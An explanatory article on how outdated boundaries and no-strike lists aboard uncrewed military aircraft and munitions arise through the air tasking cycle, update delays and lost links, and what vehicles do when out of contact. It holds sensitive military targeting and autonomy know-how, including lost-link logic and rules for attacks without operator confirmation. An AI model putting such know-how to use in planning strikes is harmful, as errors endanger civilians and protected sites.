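# Outdated boundaries and no-strike data aboard uncrewed military vehicles: delays, lost links and what a vehicle should do when it cannot be reached

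## Control measures, no-strike lists and the daily air tasking cycle

Armed forces set limits on where an uncrewed vehicle may travel and what it may attack. Before the vehicle leaves, technicians load these limits into it as coordinates, altitudes, times and lists of protected buildings. The limits keep changing while the vehicle is out because front lines move, hospitals relocate and air corridors close so that artillery can fire through them. A headquarters can correct its own records within minutes, but the copy aboard the vehicle stays the same until the vehicle receives the correction. If the radio link is down, the vehicle's software cannot check whether its copy is still correct, and people disagree about what the vehicle should do then.

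In an invented example, a technician loads the map onto an uncrewed aircraft at 21:30 on a Monday. The aircraft takes off at 22:00 for a ten-hour flight to search a valley for rocket launchers. At 00:40 friendly troops advance on the western side, and their headquarters moves a control line forward. On the near side of that line, aircraft may attack only with the ground commander's agreement. At 01:30 an artillery battery packs up, and airspace controllers reopen the closed airspace above its guns. At 02:15 a clinic opens in a school at the north end of the valley, and staff add the building to the list of places that nobody may attack. At 06:00 the day's airspace order expires and the next one takes effect. The aircraft lands at 08:00.

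Unless corrections reach it in flight, the aircraft returns with a map that is too permissive in two places (the line and the clinic) and too restrictive in one (the zone over the guns). For the last two hours, the whole map is based on an expired order. A stored limit that no longer matches the limit in force is a *stale constraint*, whether it is too permissive or too restrictive.

### The limits and who sets them

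A *control measure* is a boundary, zone, route or line that sets where forces may move or fire during stated times. US and NATO staffs use "coordination measure" as the umbrella term. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) sorts these into seven categories, including measures for airspace, for artillery and other fires, for ground maneuver and for air defense. Some measures are restrictive, such as a closed zone that keeps aircraft from flying over a battery, while others let forces engage targets quickly inside a given area.

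Controllers can keep aircraft apart in two ways. Under *positive control*, they watch each aircraft on radar and talk to it. Under *procedural control*, they rely on everyone following the same published blocks, routes and times. Small uncrewed aircraft have relied heavily on procedural control. The U.S. Air Force says that in the campaign in Iraq and Syria, satellite navigation let them hold position inside kill boxes (squares of a shared map grid) and smaller subdivisions of those boxes, so many more aircraft could fit into a confined space. This kind of separation depends on each user having the current set of blocks. If a small drone flying by published blocks has an outdated map, it may have no controller to correct it, as a crewed jet under radar control would.

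In US practice, the airspace control authority draws up the airspace measures with the other services, and the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, approves them. The airspace control authority is normally the air component commander, who is in charge of the aircraft the services make available for joint use. Ground commanders normally set the lines that govern their own maneuver.

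A *no-strike list* names objects, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack because the law or the rules of engagement protect them. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), the alliance's political council designates the protected entities, on grounds of international law or policy, and the joint headquarters maintains the list. A *restricted target list* holds valid military targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, for example with a small weapon or with a senior officer's approval. In NATO, a validation board chaired by the joint commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, decides whether a validated target goes on the ordinary list or the restricted one. A vehicle may need to store only a location, an extent and a status for each no-strike entry, but for a restricted target it must also store the condition,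 which can change while the coordinates stay the same.

Three documents carry most of this to the people who fly:

- The *air tasking order* assigns missions to aircraft and other air assets, normally for 24 hours. The *air operations center*, the headquarters that plans air operations, publishes and changes it.
- The *airspace control order* puts airspace control measures into effect for a stated period. The airspace control authority issues it, and in US practice it normally runs for the same 24 hours as the tasking order.
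- *Special instructions* go out alongside both. They hold procedures for identifying aircraft, rules for engaging targets, priorities for giving reconnaissance aircraft new tasks, and much else that does not fit on a map. Staff update them as often as they need to.

One person usually holds both air command and airspace authority, so these three documents tend to come from the same headquarters. A separate, higher headquarters owns the no-strike list. A vehicle's stored limits therefore come from at least two chains of authority, and one part can change without the other.

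Each air tasking order covers 24 hours, so longer flights are more likely to cross the changeover from one order to the next. If takeoffs are spread evenly over the day, a ten-hour sortie has a 10-in-24 chance, about 42%, of crossing a changeover. A vehicle that can stay up for more than 24 hours will cross one on every full-length flight. NATO therefore tells planners to enter long-endurance missions in successive orders.

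### Six stages from guidance to assessment

The US military produces the air tasking order through a repeating process called the joint air tasking cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) lists six stages, and the joint description made public in 2019 has the same six. The details may have changed slightly since then, and current joint publications require a military access card to read online, according to a March 2025 chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025). The invented aircraft flies under an order that runs from 06:00 Monday to 06:00 Tuesday. With the common 72-hour cycle, work on that order began at 06:00 on Friday.

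The air tasking cycle begins with *objectives, effects and guidance*. The joint force commander consults the heads of the land, sea and air components, reviews how the fighting has gone, and decides how to divide the air effort among its purposes, by priority or by percentage. At this stage, someone decided that rocket launchers in the valley mattered more than the bridges behind them. The air commander's staff then turn the commander's decision into an air operations directive.

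In *target development*, a team in the air operations center checks each target that other commands have nominated against the directive and ranks them. It draws a cut line in the ranking where the available aircraft will probably run out. The joint force commander or a delegate approves the resulting list.

In the next stage, *weaponeering and allocation*, planners pick an aimpoint, a weapon and a fuse for every approved target, estimate the probability of the desired effect and record concerns about civilian harm. The other components report how many aircraft they can spare, normally at least 36 hours before execution starts, here by 18:00 on Saturday. A planning team then matches aircraft to targets, works out refueling and the suppression of enemy air defenses, and produces a master air attack plan.

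During *production and dissemination*, the production team turns that plan into the three documents and usually sends them out the day before they take effect. The team maintains the address list and has backup means of delivery. So the map the technician loaded on Monday evening was the one published on Sunday, plus any amendments that had arrived since.

*Execution planning and force execution* covers the day of flying. Crews plan their flights, and the center redirects missions as reports come in, sometimes after takeoff. The air commander may redirect aircraft that the other components have handed over for joint use. Other aircraft, which can include army drones, appear in the air tasking order only so that everyone knows where they are. Redirecting one of those requires the consent of its own commander or the joint force commander.

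The last stage, *assessment*, runs on for days or weeks as evidence of the results comes in, including evidence of harm to civilians.

Each order takes days to build but covers only one day, so several are always in progress. The U.S. Air Force counts at least five: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production, one in detailed planning and one at the stage of objectives and guidance. When staff add the clinic to the no-strike list at 02:15 on Tuesday, they have to correct the order in force and make sure that the orders behind it also reflect the change. Otherwise the clinic could lose its protection at 06:00, when the next order takes effect.

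Bombers based outside the theater can take off before the center publishes the order that covers their attack. In that case, it is normal procedure for crews to leave with the latest draft and depend on updates in flight.

### How old an order is when a vehicle flies under it

If planning takes *P* hours, from the commander's guidance to the start of execution, then the guidance behind a mission is *P* + *t* hours old at hour *t* of the 24-hour execution period, unless the commander has changed it in the meantime. Staffs in the US joint system normally plan over 72 to 96 hours. The U.S. Air Force gives a wider range of 44 to 96 hours.

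| Planning time | Age of guidance when execution starts | Halfway through | When execution ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 hours | 44 hours | 56 hours | 68 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 84 hours | 96 hours |
| 96 hours | 96 hours | 108 hours | 120 hours |

The hypothetical aircraft takes off 16 hours into the execution of Monday's order, when the guidance behind its mission is 88 hours old. At 06:00 that guidance is 96 hours old, and Tuesday's order takes over. If the aircraft has Tuesday's order aboard, the age of its guidance drops to 72 hours, because that order is based on guidance from Saturday morning. If it has only Monday's order, its guidance is 98 hours old when it lands.

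The age of a stored boundary is counted from its last confirmed update, not from the start of the tasking cycle, because staff can amend a control measure at any time between the guidance and the flight, or during the flight. The aircraft's copy of the ground line was three hours and ten minutes old when the line moved at 00:40 and made the copy wrong. The guidance to hunt rocket launchers was more than 90 hours old by then and still sound. An international border on the same map might not have moved for decades. A copy's age is the time in which the boundary could have changed, but whether it did change depends on the kind of limit and on how fast the fighting moves.

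The 72-hour figure in most complaints about the air tasking cycle means that a mission's purpose was chosen about three days before the flight, not that the vehicle's stored boundaries are three days old. A shorter planning cycle would let planners choose the purpose using more recent information. It would not make the stored map any less likely to become outdated, because that happens after the map is loaded.

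### The 1991 Gulf War

*The Air Tasking Order*, an undated essay from the US Air Force's LeMay Center for doctrine, traces the daily order to the St. Mihiel offensive of the First World War. Colonel Billy Mitchell and General Mason Patrick had to direct 1,476 aircraft from five nations, so they issued a "plan of employment" telling each branch of aviation what to do. According to the essay, the modern version became established in the Gulf War of 1991, when planners had no other practical way to coordinate thousands of sorties a day.

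*How to Command and Control a War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the air tasking order as a 600-page computer printout. Getting it to the fleet became a well-known embarrassment of the war. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Navy had no compatible system for receiving the order electronically, so each day two S-3 antisubmarine aircraft flew paper copies to six carriers, whose staffs needed them to write the next day's flight schedules. The aircraft and carrier counts come from that site alone, but the Navy's own postwar reports also listed problems with producing the order and delivering it to naval forces.

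The lack of a system able to receive the air tasking order seems to have been a bigger obstacle than slow radio links. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that before the war only four or five Navy command ships had the relevant satellite equipment, and that they got at most 9.6 kilobits per second from it. By a rough calculation, 600 pages at 2,500 characters a page come to 12 million bits, which a clear link at that rate would carry in about 21 minutes. Densely printed wide computer paper might have pushed the time past an hour, still a small part of a day. Sharing the channel with other traffic would have added to that, and ships without the equipment would have waited longer. A National Defense University paper by Sessions and Jones describes a similar problem in the same war. Air defense ships in the Gulf could not exchange data directly with the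 radar aircraft covering the land side of the theater, and had to take early-warning data from Marine Corps centers ashore.

After the first two days, the center also finished the air tasking order late, which affected operations. Once coalition aircraft had destroyed the large fixed targets, the order became a poor fit for fast-moving events. Kill boxes helped by letting people nearer the fighting choose targets in real time inside an area the order had already set aside. Less officially, the Marines wrote enough slack into their entries to let their commander fly what he wanted, then paid attention mainly to the special instructions. Navy planners at first listed honestly what they meant to fly, but after a few days they copied the Marines. A published order may therefore not be a full record of what aircraft will do.

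The delivery problem proved fixable. Lambeth (2004) reports in *The New Face of Naval Strike Warfare* that by the 2003 war in Iraq, the six participating carrier air wings had representatives inside the air operations center, and that shipboard software automatically searched the daily plan for the parts that concerned the Navy.

### Why the cycle persists

Planning time has been harder to shorten than delivery time, partly for physical reasons. Ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan, and the aircraft and their tankers may have to come from distant airfields. The U.S. Air Force calls the 24-hour order and the process behind it a direct consequence of these constraints.

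Air forces also plan centrally because none has enough tankers, rescue helicopters or jammers to give every commander their own. If two commanders each make a sensible local decision to use the same tanker at 03:00, one strike package runs short of fuel, which also disrupts any operation that depends on that strike. The LeMay Center makes this its main argument for central planning, and warns that without central command "guidance may become stale". It says that proposals for bottom-up control usually assume, among other things, that the commander's intent will stay fairly stable and that the people closest to the action see the situation best. The Center accepts that these assumptions may hold for some specific problems, but wants them checked each time.

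The argument is strong for large aircraft but much weaker for a small drone that two soldiers launch from a truck, because the drone needs no tanker or distant runway. It still needs the airspace half of the system because it shares the sky with artillery shells and helicopters. One could reasonably exempt small uncrewed aircraft from the three-day tasking process but still require them to carry current control measures.

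### Attempts to shorten it

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the Air Force. At a 2016 conference, Major General Thomas Deale, then director of operations at Air Combat Command, called the 72-hour method "archaic" and compared it to broadcast television in an age of on-demand viewing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted strike aircraft to leave base with only a general destination and receive their targets in the last stage of the flight.

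The U.S. Air Force responded to a version of this complaint in its doctrine the same year. It called it a misperception that a request must arrive 72 to 96 hours ahead, since aircraft can strike a target within minutes of the information arriving. They do this through *dynamic targeting*, which follows the same steps as ordinary targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) but compresses them and uses aircraft already on a mission. Both sides have a point, because the fast process exists but depends on aircraft that the slow process put in the air. Deale's scheme would make the fast process normal, which would make it more important that stored limits are up to date. An aircraft that gets its target ten minutes before weapon release needs current limits for that target, in a place its planners may never have studied.

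Software has sped up the writing of air tasking orders. Brian W. Everstine reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine that in May 2021 the air operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar became the first to generate the orders operationally with a cloud-based system from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. Artificial intelligence could be the next step, saving many staff hours on allocation problems such as matching weapons to targets and aircraft to missions. *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (CDO Magazine, 2025) reports that the Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1, issued that year, points out gaps in existing guidance on AI and collects emerging good practice for commanders. But the LeMay Center wants proof, in each setting, that weighted rules can adequately describe the planning task, and it expects people to lose the skills they hand over.

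The possible gain is limited. If software cut 12 hours from a 72-hour cycle, guidance would be 60 hours old at the start of execution and 84 hours old at the end, an improvement of 12% to 17%. Halving the cycle would reduce those ages to 36 and 60 hours. To go much lower, an air force would have to change how it bases, fuels and arms its aircraft, or issue orders that cover less than a day.

### NATO practice

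NATO's air tasking cycle is close to the American one. It also has six phases, with slightly different names, and the alliance's February 2026 doctrine still has an order that normally lasts 24 hours within a 72-hour cycle. NATO's joint coordination board tries to align the components' plans three to ten days ahead, so the broadest guidance behind an order can predate its cycle. Croatia, however, has recorded a reservation that its national forces do not follow the NATO structure, including the air operations centre.

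Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), a component commander sends a standard request for a control measure to the joint airspace coordination centre. The centre settles conflicts between requests where it can and refers the rest through the airspace control authority to the joint commander. It then activates, changes or cancels measures by issuing the airspace control order. The airspace control authority may also let an operations centre or another control element agree a change directly with the affected airspace users before the order is formally amended. Commanders must therefore obey both the latest order and any activated measures it does not contain. A vehicle loaded only with that order can lack a boundary that is already in force.

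## How a change reaches a vehicle in flight

On the invented night, two changes have to reach the aircraft. At 02:15 the clinic opens in the school. At 03:00 the artillery battery that packed up earlier arrives at a new position and asks for a closed zone above its guns from 03:15. The aircraft is then 60 kilometers from the edge of that zone and flying toward it at 200 kilometers an hour, so it will reach it at 03:18.

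Airspace staff handle the change to the zone, and most of their work is settling conflicts with other users of the same airspace. The clinic change goes to intelligence analysts, who mostly check that the building is a clinic and that its coordinates are right.

### Requesting and approving the zone

The battery's headquarters sends its request to the joint airspace coordination centre, where staff check it for conflicts. If a helicopter route runs through the zone, someone has to move the route, hold the battery's fire or take the dispute to the joint commander. How long this takes depends mainly on how crowded the airspace is.

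NATO doctrine sets no general time limit for these steps. The airspace control plan, which staff write for each operation, sets the deadlines for requests and the timetable for sending out the order. When an order changes during its period of effect, staff should send the change to the affected units "as soon as possible", which could mean two minutes or an hour. The regular order goes out well before it takes effect, so each unit has time to pick out the parts that concern it, but units don't have that time when a change is urgent.

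A commander can shorten the route a change takes by using *dynamic procedural control*, in which an organization with a good picture of the fighting itself adjusts times and boundaries inside one block of airspace and keeps the airspace control authority informed. This can take a lot of people and radio capacity, so a force may be able to sustain it only for a limited time.

If nobody can reach the aircraft in time, the artillery battery can hold its fire, or a commander can accept the risk. NATO's sample risk table allows shells to pass within 1 kilometer of an uncrewed aircraft, or closer if it is small, when the ground commander who owns the aircraft agrees. Shells may pass within 2 kilometers of a crewed airplane, but only when the fire is urgent and supports troops in contact. Artillery officers may therefore be less willing to hold fire for a drone that has missed an update than for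 a pilot who has.

### From the controller to the aircraft's memory

For US forces, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), sets out the controller's part of the job. When a crew checks in, a controller confirms the aircraft's identity and position, passes on airspace changes and makes sure the crew has the current *WORDS*, which are numbered bulletins about the operating area, covering matters such as new threats and changes of timing. If the crew has bulletin 1 and the current one is bulletin 2, the controller sends only bulletin 2. A crew with neither receives both. The numbering lets both sides see at once that something is missing, which they could not do with a map without a version number.

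Controllers send the bulletins by data link when possible and otherwise by voice. Waiting for radio time is a likely cause of delay, because ALSSA puts these updates in the last of six priority classes, behind emergencies, threat warnings and reports on enemy aircraft. A warning that an aircraft was about to fly over firing guns would presumably count as flight safety and go first, but a new no-strike entry might have to wait until an air battle was over.

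Crews of uncrewed aircraft check in by text chat, so a message about a new zone reaches the people at the ground station but not the aircraft's memory. If an operator is steering the aircraft, they can fly around the zone, and the outdated copy aboard does no harm unless the link fails. If the aircraft is following a stored route, someone has to enter the new zone and upload it. NATO wants control systems to exchange data directly as far as possible but considers full compatibility unlikely, so in some units a person will have to copy coordinates from one screen to another.

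Transmitting a change should take almost no time. A zone with 20 corners comes to about 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, at 8 bytes a corner plus heights, times and an identifier. At 9.6 kilobits per second, the best rate Navy command ships had before the 1991 Gulf War, sending it takes a sixth of a second. Jamming, hills and gaps in satellite coverage cause the long delays, which can last for the rest of the flight.

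The software aboard then has to store the zone and check it against the route. There is a conflict if the aircraft would at any moment be inside the zone's outline and height limits while the zone is in effect. The software must also check the places where the aircraft would go in an emergency and the routes to them. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes fail-safe software for a small civil rotorcraft that relies on such a check. It assumes that planners set the flight boundary correctly before launch, and that every waypoint, every leg between waypoints and every emergency hovering point lies inside it. A zone that arrives in mid-flight could make those assumptions false. The battery also needs boundaries that keep an aircraft out of an area. The autopilot in *DesCert* supports these, but the team switched them off and used only boundaries that keep the aircraft in.

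Finally, the aircraft acknowledges the update. An acknowledgment might mean only that the radio received the message, that the software stored the zone, or that the aircraft has changed its route. The battery commander needs to know whether the route has changed. The civil design sends messages over MAVLink, a common drone protocol that does not guarantee delivery, so the software may have to keep checking the vehicle's state to find out whether a command arrived. The fail-safe function can also run on a separate computer from the flight software, in which case one computer could have an update that the other lacks.

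### How a building gets onto the no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) contains the US rules for the clinic. This instruction became public through a freedom-of-information release, and later editions may differ in detail. It sorts protected facilities into two categories. Category I covers the most sensitive, including medical facilities, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas. Category II covers the rest, such as homes, markets and power stations.

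Schools and clinics are both in Category I, so the building in the valley should have been on the list before the clinic moved in. Suppose nobody had recorded it. That can happen in a small place, because analysts without a target list or search area start with national capitals and work down by city size, leaving towns of 20,000 people or fewer until last.

An aid organization reports the clinic. The Joint Chiefs expect such reports to arrive by phone, fax and email as well as through official channels. An analyst records the building's function and location, ideally with its exact outline and how long the occupants expect to stay. The no-strike nomination then goes to the intelligence center responsible for that type of facility, which confirms the function. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supervises these centers, checks for database errors, such as two names for one building or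 coordinates that mark the middle of a city. The position has to be as accurate as a target's. The Joint Chiefs consider satellite images with 5-meter resolution too coarse for the software that estimates damage to nearby buildings.

Verification can be slow, so a command may list an at-risk building before the checks are complete. In the invented scenario, this is probably the only way to protect the clinic before morning.

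The geographic combatant commander, who commands US forces in a region, approves the list or delegates the task. Lawyers, civil affairs officers and coalition liaison officers should give their views first. To save time, reviewers may look only at additions and deletions, since others have already verified the older entries.

Staff distribute the approved list mainly through the Modernized Integrated Database, a shared US intelligence database. Allies and units without access to it receive the list by web page, email or military message. Each commander must ensure that the list reaches every level below, and every extra level or separate system can add delay. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that late distribution raises the risk of unintended damage, but they set no time limit in hours or minutes for verification, approval or distribution. Each command sets its own timelines, and updates should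 go out at intervals that suit the pace of operations.

Removing a building from the no-strike list requires more authority than adding one. Normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative can change an entry's status, and the command has to log the time and the reason. However, forces may attack a listed building without changing its status if troops are taking fire from it, or if intelligence confirms a military use and the need to strike is urgent. Software that treated every stored entry as an absolute bar would be stricter than the US rule. When a building becomes a lawful target, its protected record normally stays in the database, but commands should work to remove the record if the building has not returned to civilian use after 12 months.

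### Who checks the list before an attack

The invented aircraft carries a copy of the no-strike list, but the US instruction describes a check at headquarters and does not mention a copy aboard a vehicle. Before an attack, staff must check every target against the latest list, including targets that appear at short notice. They can display the list as a map layer on their command systems. Drones seem to follow the same procedure as crewed aircraft. In a US lawsuit over drone strikes, Manes submitted a Defense Department letter stating that the military generally treats weapons fired from drones the same as those fired from other aircraft. Briefing slides that came with the letter covered the no-strike method.

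If an operator has to release every weapon by remote command, the current list needs to be at headquarters, and an outdated copy aboard matters much less. A lost link also stops the attack, because the operator can no longer give the command. If the vehicle selects its own target after launch, staff can check in advance every target it might choose, or confine it to an area they have already searched for protected buildings, but they cannot check a target they do not know about. Once the link is down, that check gets older with every minute of flight, and the vehicle could take account of the clinic only if it had the new entry aboard.

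Allies may also apply the no-strike list differently. The United States has recorded a reservation about how NATO's targeting doctrine describes the intelligence required before forces engage a listed object. It has also rejected the doctrine's presumption that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. Two allied vehicles could therefore carry the same entry but need different instructions for handling it.

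### Dynamic retasking

*Dynamic retasking* means giving a vehicle or weapon a new task or target after the day's order has been published, often in flight. In US practice, the request often comes from troops who need air support sooner than the planning cycle can provide it. According to ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024), the troops' controllers send the request over a dedicated radio network shared with the air support operations center. The air component then assigns an aircraft kept ready for such requests under the day's order, or diverts one from another mission. ALSSA notes that the aircraft may not be the best one for the job. A controller gives the crew the new target, and staff check it against the no-strike list and estimate the damage to its surroundings. The delays come from these checks, approval at several levels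 of command and the search for a suitable aircraft. If the aircraft navigates by a stored map, someone also has to send it the control measures for the new area.

The Tomahawk cruise missile can accept a new target in flight. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Block IV version entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. Controllers can switch the missile to any of 15 targets stored before launch or send it the coordinates of a new one, and it can circle while they decide. Planning time before launch also fell from 80 hours to 1 hour, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops*.

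Two sets of tests in 2015 demonstrated the link. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes a January test in which the destroyer USS Kidd fired a missile on a preplanned route. A surveillance aircraft sent the position of a moving ship to a control center at China Lake in California, which passed it to the missile, and the missile hit the ship. Raytheon announced the other test that October, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015). In that test, a missile photographed the ground with its own camera, sent the picture to fleet headquarters and began to circle. Aerospace Testing International reports that controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island off California, about 13,000 kilometers away.

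Distance is therefore not a great obstacle when the link works. NAVAIR's description does not include the time between a controller's decision and the missile's turn, which matters because a missile flying at about 880 kilometers an hour covers almost 15 kilometers a minute. Controllers could protect the clinic by using the same link to send the missile elsewhere. They would have to notice the conflict between the target and the new entry themselves, because the published descriptions of the missile do not indicate that it could detect the conflict on its own.

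### An update that arrived and had no effect

In December 2020 the US Air Force tested a small group of bombs that were meant to choose targets together. The program, Golden Horde, fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a sensor that detects GPS jammers, and a processor. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) confirmed what went wrong in a published account of the test.

An F-16 released two of the bombs on December 15. They established radio contact with each other and detected a jammer. Their software applied rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand and ranked the jammer below other targets. The bombs then identified the two highest-priority targets. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the processor's guidance commands never went to the navigation system. Without the new target locations, both bombs hit a preset fail-safe point.

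The radio link between the bombs had worked, so a controller watching only the radio traffic could have concluded that the bombs were heading for the new targets. The fail-safe point kept the error from becoming dangerous, but only because planners had picked a safe place that was still safe when the bombs arrived.

The laboratory fixed the fault quickly. AFRL (2021) reports that on February 19, after engineers had tested the corrected software on the ground with real hardware in the loop, four bombs divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. It also reports that on May 25 two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent the bombs an update in flight that directed them to a new high-priority target. For all three tests, the laboratory describes in-flight changes to targets but does not report changing the preloaded rules after release, which a new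 no-strike entry would have required.

### What a vehicle does when the link drops

A *lost link* means that a vehicle and its operator can no longer exchange messages. Planners decide before takeoff what the vehicle should do if this happens. In a typical programmed response described by NATO, the aircraft may circle while it tries to regain contact, then continue to an alternative airfield or return to base. Airspace staff also need to know this route, because nobody will be able to contact the aircraft while it flies it.

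Shankar and colleagues give exact rules for their small civil rotorcraft, a research design for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. Military systems may use different times and actions. The rotorcraft and the ground station regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats.

1. If no heartbeat arrives from the ground station for 3 seconds, the software treats the link as lost.
2. The vehicle flies to a *rally point*, a hovering place that planners chose before launch, and circles there.
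3. It tries for 5 seconds to restore a stable connection.
4. If that fails, it returns to its launch point and ends the mission.
5. If it succeeds, it continues the mission, and the software adds one to a count of lost links.
6. When the count reaches three, the vehicle returns to the launch point even though the link is working again, because the software now treats the link as unreliable.

The 3-second limit keeps the vehicle from reacting to a single missed heartbeat. The count deals with a link that keeps failing and recovering, which could otherwise send the vehicle back and forth between its route and the rally point until the battery ran low. The whole process takes longer than the two short limits because the vehicle also has to fly to the rally point. If the rally point is 2 kilometers away and the vehicle flies at 10 meters a second, 208 seconds pass between the last heartbeat and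 the decision to go home.

A lost link has the lowest priority of the six emergencies the software handles. Low battery comes first, then loss of GPS, then crossing a boundary. If a jammer blocks GPS and the radio together, the vehicle therefore follows the GPS rule. It hovers for 5 seconds, uses only its motion sensors to fly back to the last waypoint it completed, and lands there, which may be far from its launch point.

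None of the lost-link steps deals with the age of the stored map. When contact returns, the vehicle continues its mission, and the published sequence includes no step for collecting the changes it missed. The risk is small in this design because the vehicle resumes its mission only if the outage was short, but it would be larger for a military aircraft that circled for an hour before regaining contact. Numbered updates like those US controllers use would be a simple remedy. The aircraft would transmit the number of its last update, and the ground station would send the later ones before the mission continued.

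The flight home also relies on the old map. If the invented aircraft lost its link 400 kilometers from base, it would take two hours to return at 200 kilometers an hour, and nobody could correct its limits during that time. The battery's new zone might lie across its path.

### Four kinds of staleness

Software aboard a vehicle can detect a lost link because the heartbeats stop. It gets no such warning when the link works but staff are still verifying the clinic, or have approved the entry and not yet sent it. A stored limit may therefore be more outdated than the time since the last contact indicates.

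| Kind of staleness | Example | Usual causes | Would a better radio link help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet decided | The clinic is open, but nobody has approved its entry | Late reports, verification, disputes between airspace users | No |
| Decided but not sent | The entry is in the database, but the ground station has not passed it to the aircraft | Separate computer systems, several levels of command, low radio priority | Only if the delay is a wait for radio time |
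| Sent but not received | The operator uploads the new zone while the link is down | Jamming, terrain, gaps in coverage, a protocol that does not guarantee delivery | Yes |
| Received but not applied | The Golden Horde bombs chose new targets, but the locations never reached their navigation systems | Wrong software, a fault between onboard computers, a route that nobody rechecked | No |

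## The case for continuing within the last orders received

Some officers and analysts want a vehicle that loses its link to continue its task within limits its commander set before launch. Under such a rule, the invented aircraft would keep searching the valley for rocket launchers after losing contact. It would observe the boundaries, times and prohibitions in its memory until it received new ones.

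The main argument for continuing is that in a war like the one in Ukraine, links fail all the time. David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan write in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting the enemy to jam or spoof the control link within minutes. If a drone has 30 minutes of battery and jamming starts after five, a rule that sends it home on loss of contact wastes most of the flight. The rule would also let the enemy decide where drones can work, because a jammer beside a headquarters would turn back every drone that came near.

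Petraeus and Flanagan report that drones on both sides increasingly switch to onboard programming when jamming cuts the link, and carry on until contact returns or the mission is over. In their most detailed example, Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade opened an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 with only uncrewed ground and air vehicles, and lost none of them to jamming. But people controlled those vehicles remotely, and careful planning and radio discipline protected the links. The attack is therefore evidence that a force can sometimes avoid losing contact, not that vehicles perform well after losing it.

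### Corbett's reconnaissance drone

In a July 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the US Army Cyber Institute, proposed giving drones a version of *commander's intent*. This is the statement in which a commander tells subordinates what end state to reach and which key tasks to perform. Soldiers rely on it when the plan fails or they can't reach headquarters. Corbett focuses on the key tasks because they are discrete enough to turn into machine instructions.

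In his example, a ground unit has to find certain enemy systems, ranked by importance, and direct artillery onto them. Planners have marked the areas where they expect the systems to be.

1. Operators launch camera drones, and jamming soon cuts the control links.
2. Each drone switches to its preloaded key tasks and flies to the marked areas in order.
3. At each area, recognition software compares the video with the list of enemy systems.
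4. If it finds a match, the software calculates a map position for the target. If GPS is also down, it works from motion sensors and a map that it builds from its surroundings.
5. The drone flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until contact returns.
6. It transmits the target's position, and the operator sends it out again with the same intent or a new one.

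The drone in this example never has to fire, so staff can check each target against the current no-strike list before the artillery shoots. An outdated airspace boundary could still put the drone in the path of shells.

The drawback is a delay in reporting. If the drone has to fly 10 kilometers at 60 kilometers an hour to regain contact, its report is ten minutes old on arrival, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be almost 7 kilometers from where the drone saw it.

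*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes how Team CoSTAR used much the same pattern to fly its drones in a robotics competition. The operator specified a mission while the drone was in the staging area or still in sight, and the drone then flew out of radio contact and returned before its battery ran out. Afterwards, the team searched the recordings for targets. The missions were simple, and for one of the two drones each was a single goal point. Corbett's drone has to do more, and he acknowledges that no single military system had combined the necessary parts when he wrote.

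### Limits that need no link

Petraeus and Flanagan apply the idea to armed vehicles, eventually in large formations. A commander would specify which actions the software may take, which it may not, and what it should do in unforeseen conditions. The limits would include geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and *abort criteria* (conditions for giving up the mission). For the invented aircraft, a commander might permit attacks on rocket launchers only inside the valley and only until 06:00, and order it to abandon any attack if it could not locate the target to within 100 meters.

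A vehicle can apply all of these with a clock, a map and its own sensors, so they stay in force even when jamming keeps an operator from saying no.

In one of the article's examples, a commander might authorize attacks on armored vehicles moving within a defined corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. When the link is down, nobody can confirm, so the vehicle is not allowed to attack those targets. This assumes that the software treats a missing answer as a refusal, because if it took 30 seconds of silence as consent, the rule would only delay the attack.

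A circle with a radius of 500 meters covers 0.79 square kilometers. If the valley measures 10 kilometers by 3, four well-separated schools and clinics would close about a tenth of it. A town of 5 square kilometers with a dozen such buildings could be almost entirely closed, since their circles add up to 9.4 square kilometers before any overlap. The rule is less restrictive against moving targets. An armored vehicle driving at 30 kilometers an hour crosses the widest part of a circle in two minutes, and an aircraft could follow it until it left. The aircraft could not attack a launcher parked beside a school until the link returned.

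Jammers can also block GPS, making distances less certain. If the software's estimate of a target's position could be wrong by 200 meters, it has to keep 700 meters clear to be sure of 500, which nearly doubles the closed area.

The last orders received don't protect a new clinic or a school that nobody recorded before takeoff. The aircraft's map has no-strike circles only around recorded sites, so the software would treat a launcher across the street from an unrecorded one as an ordinary target.

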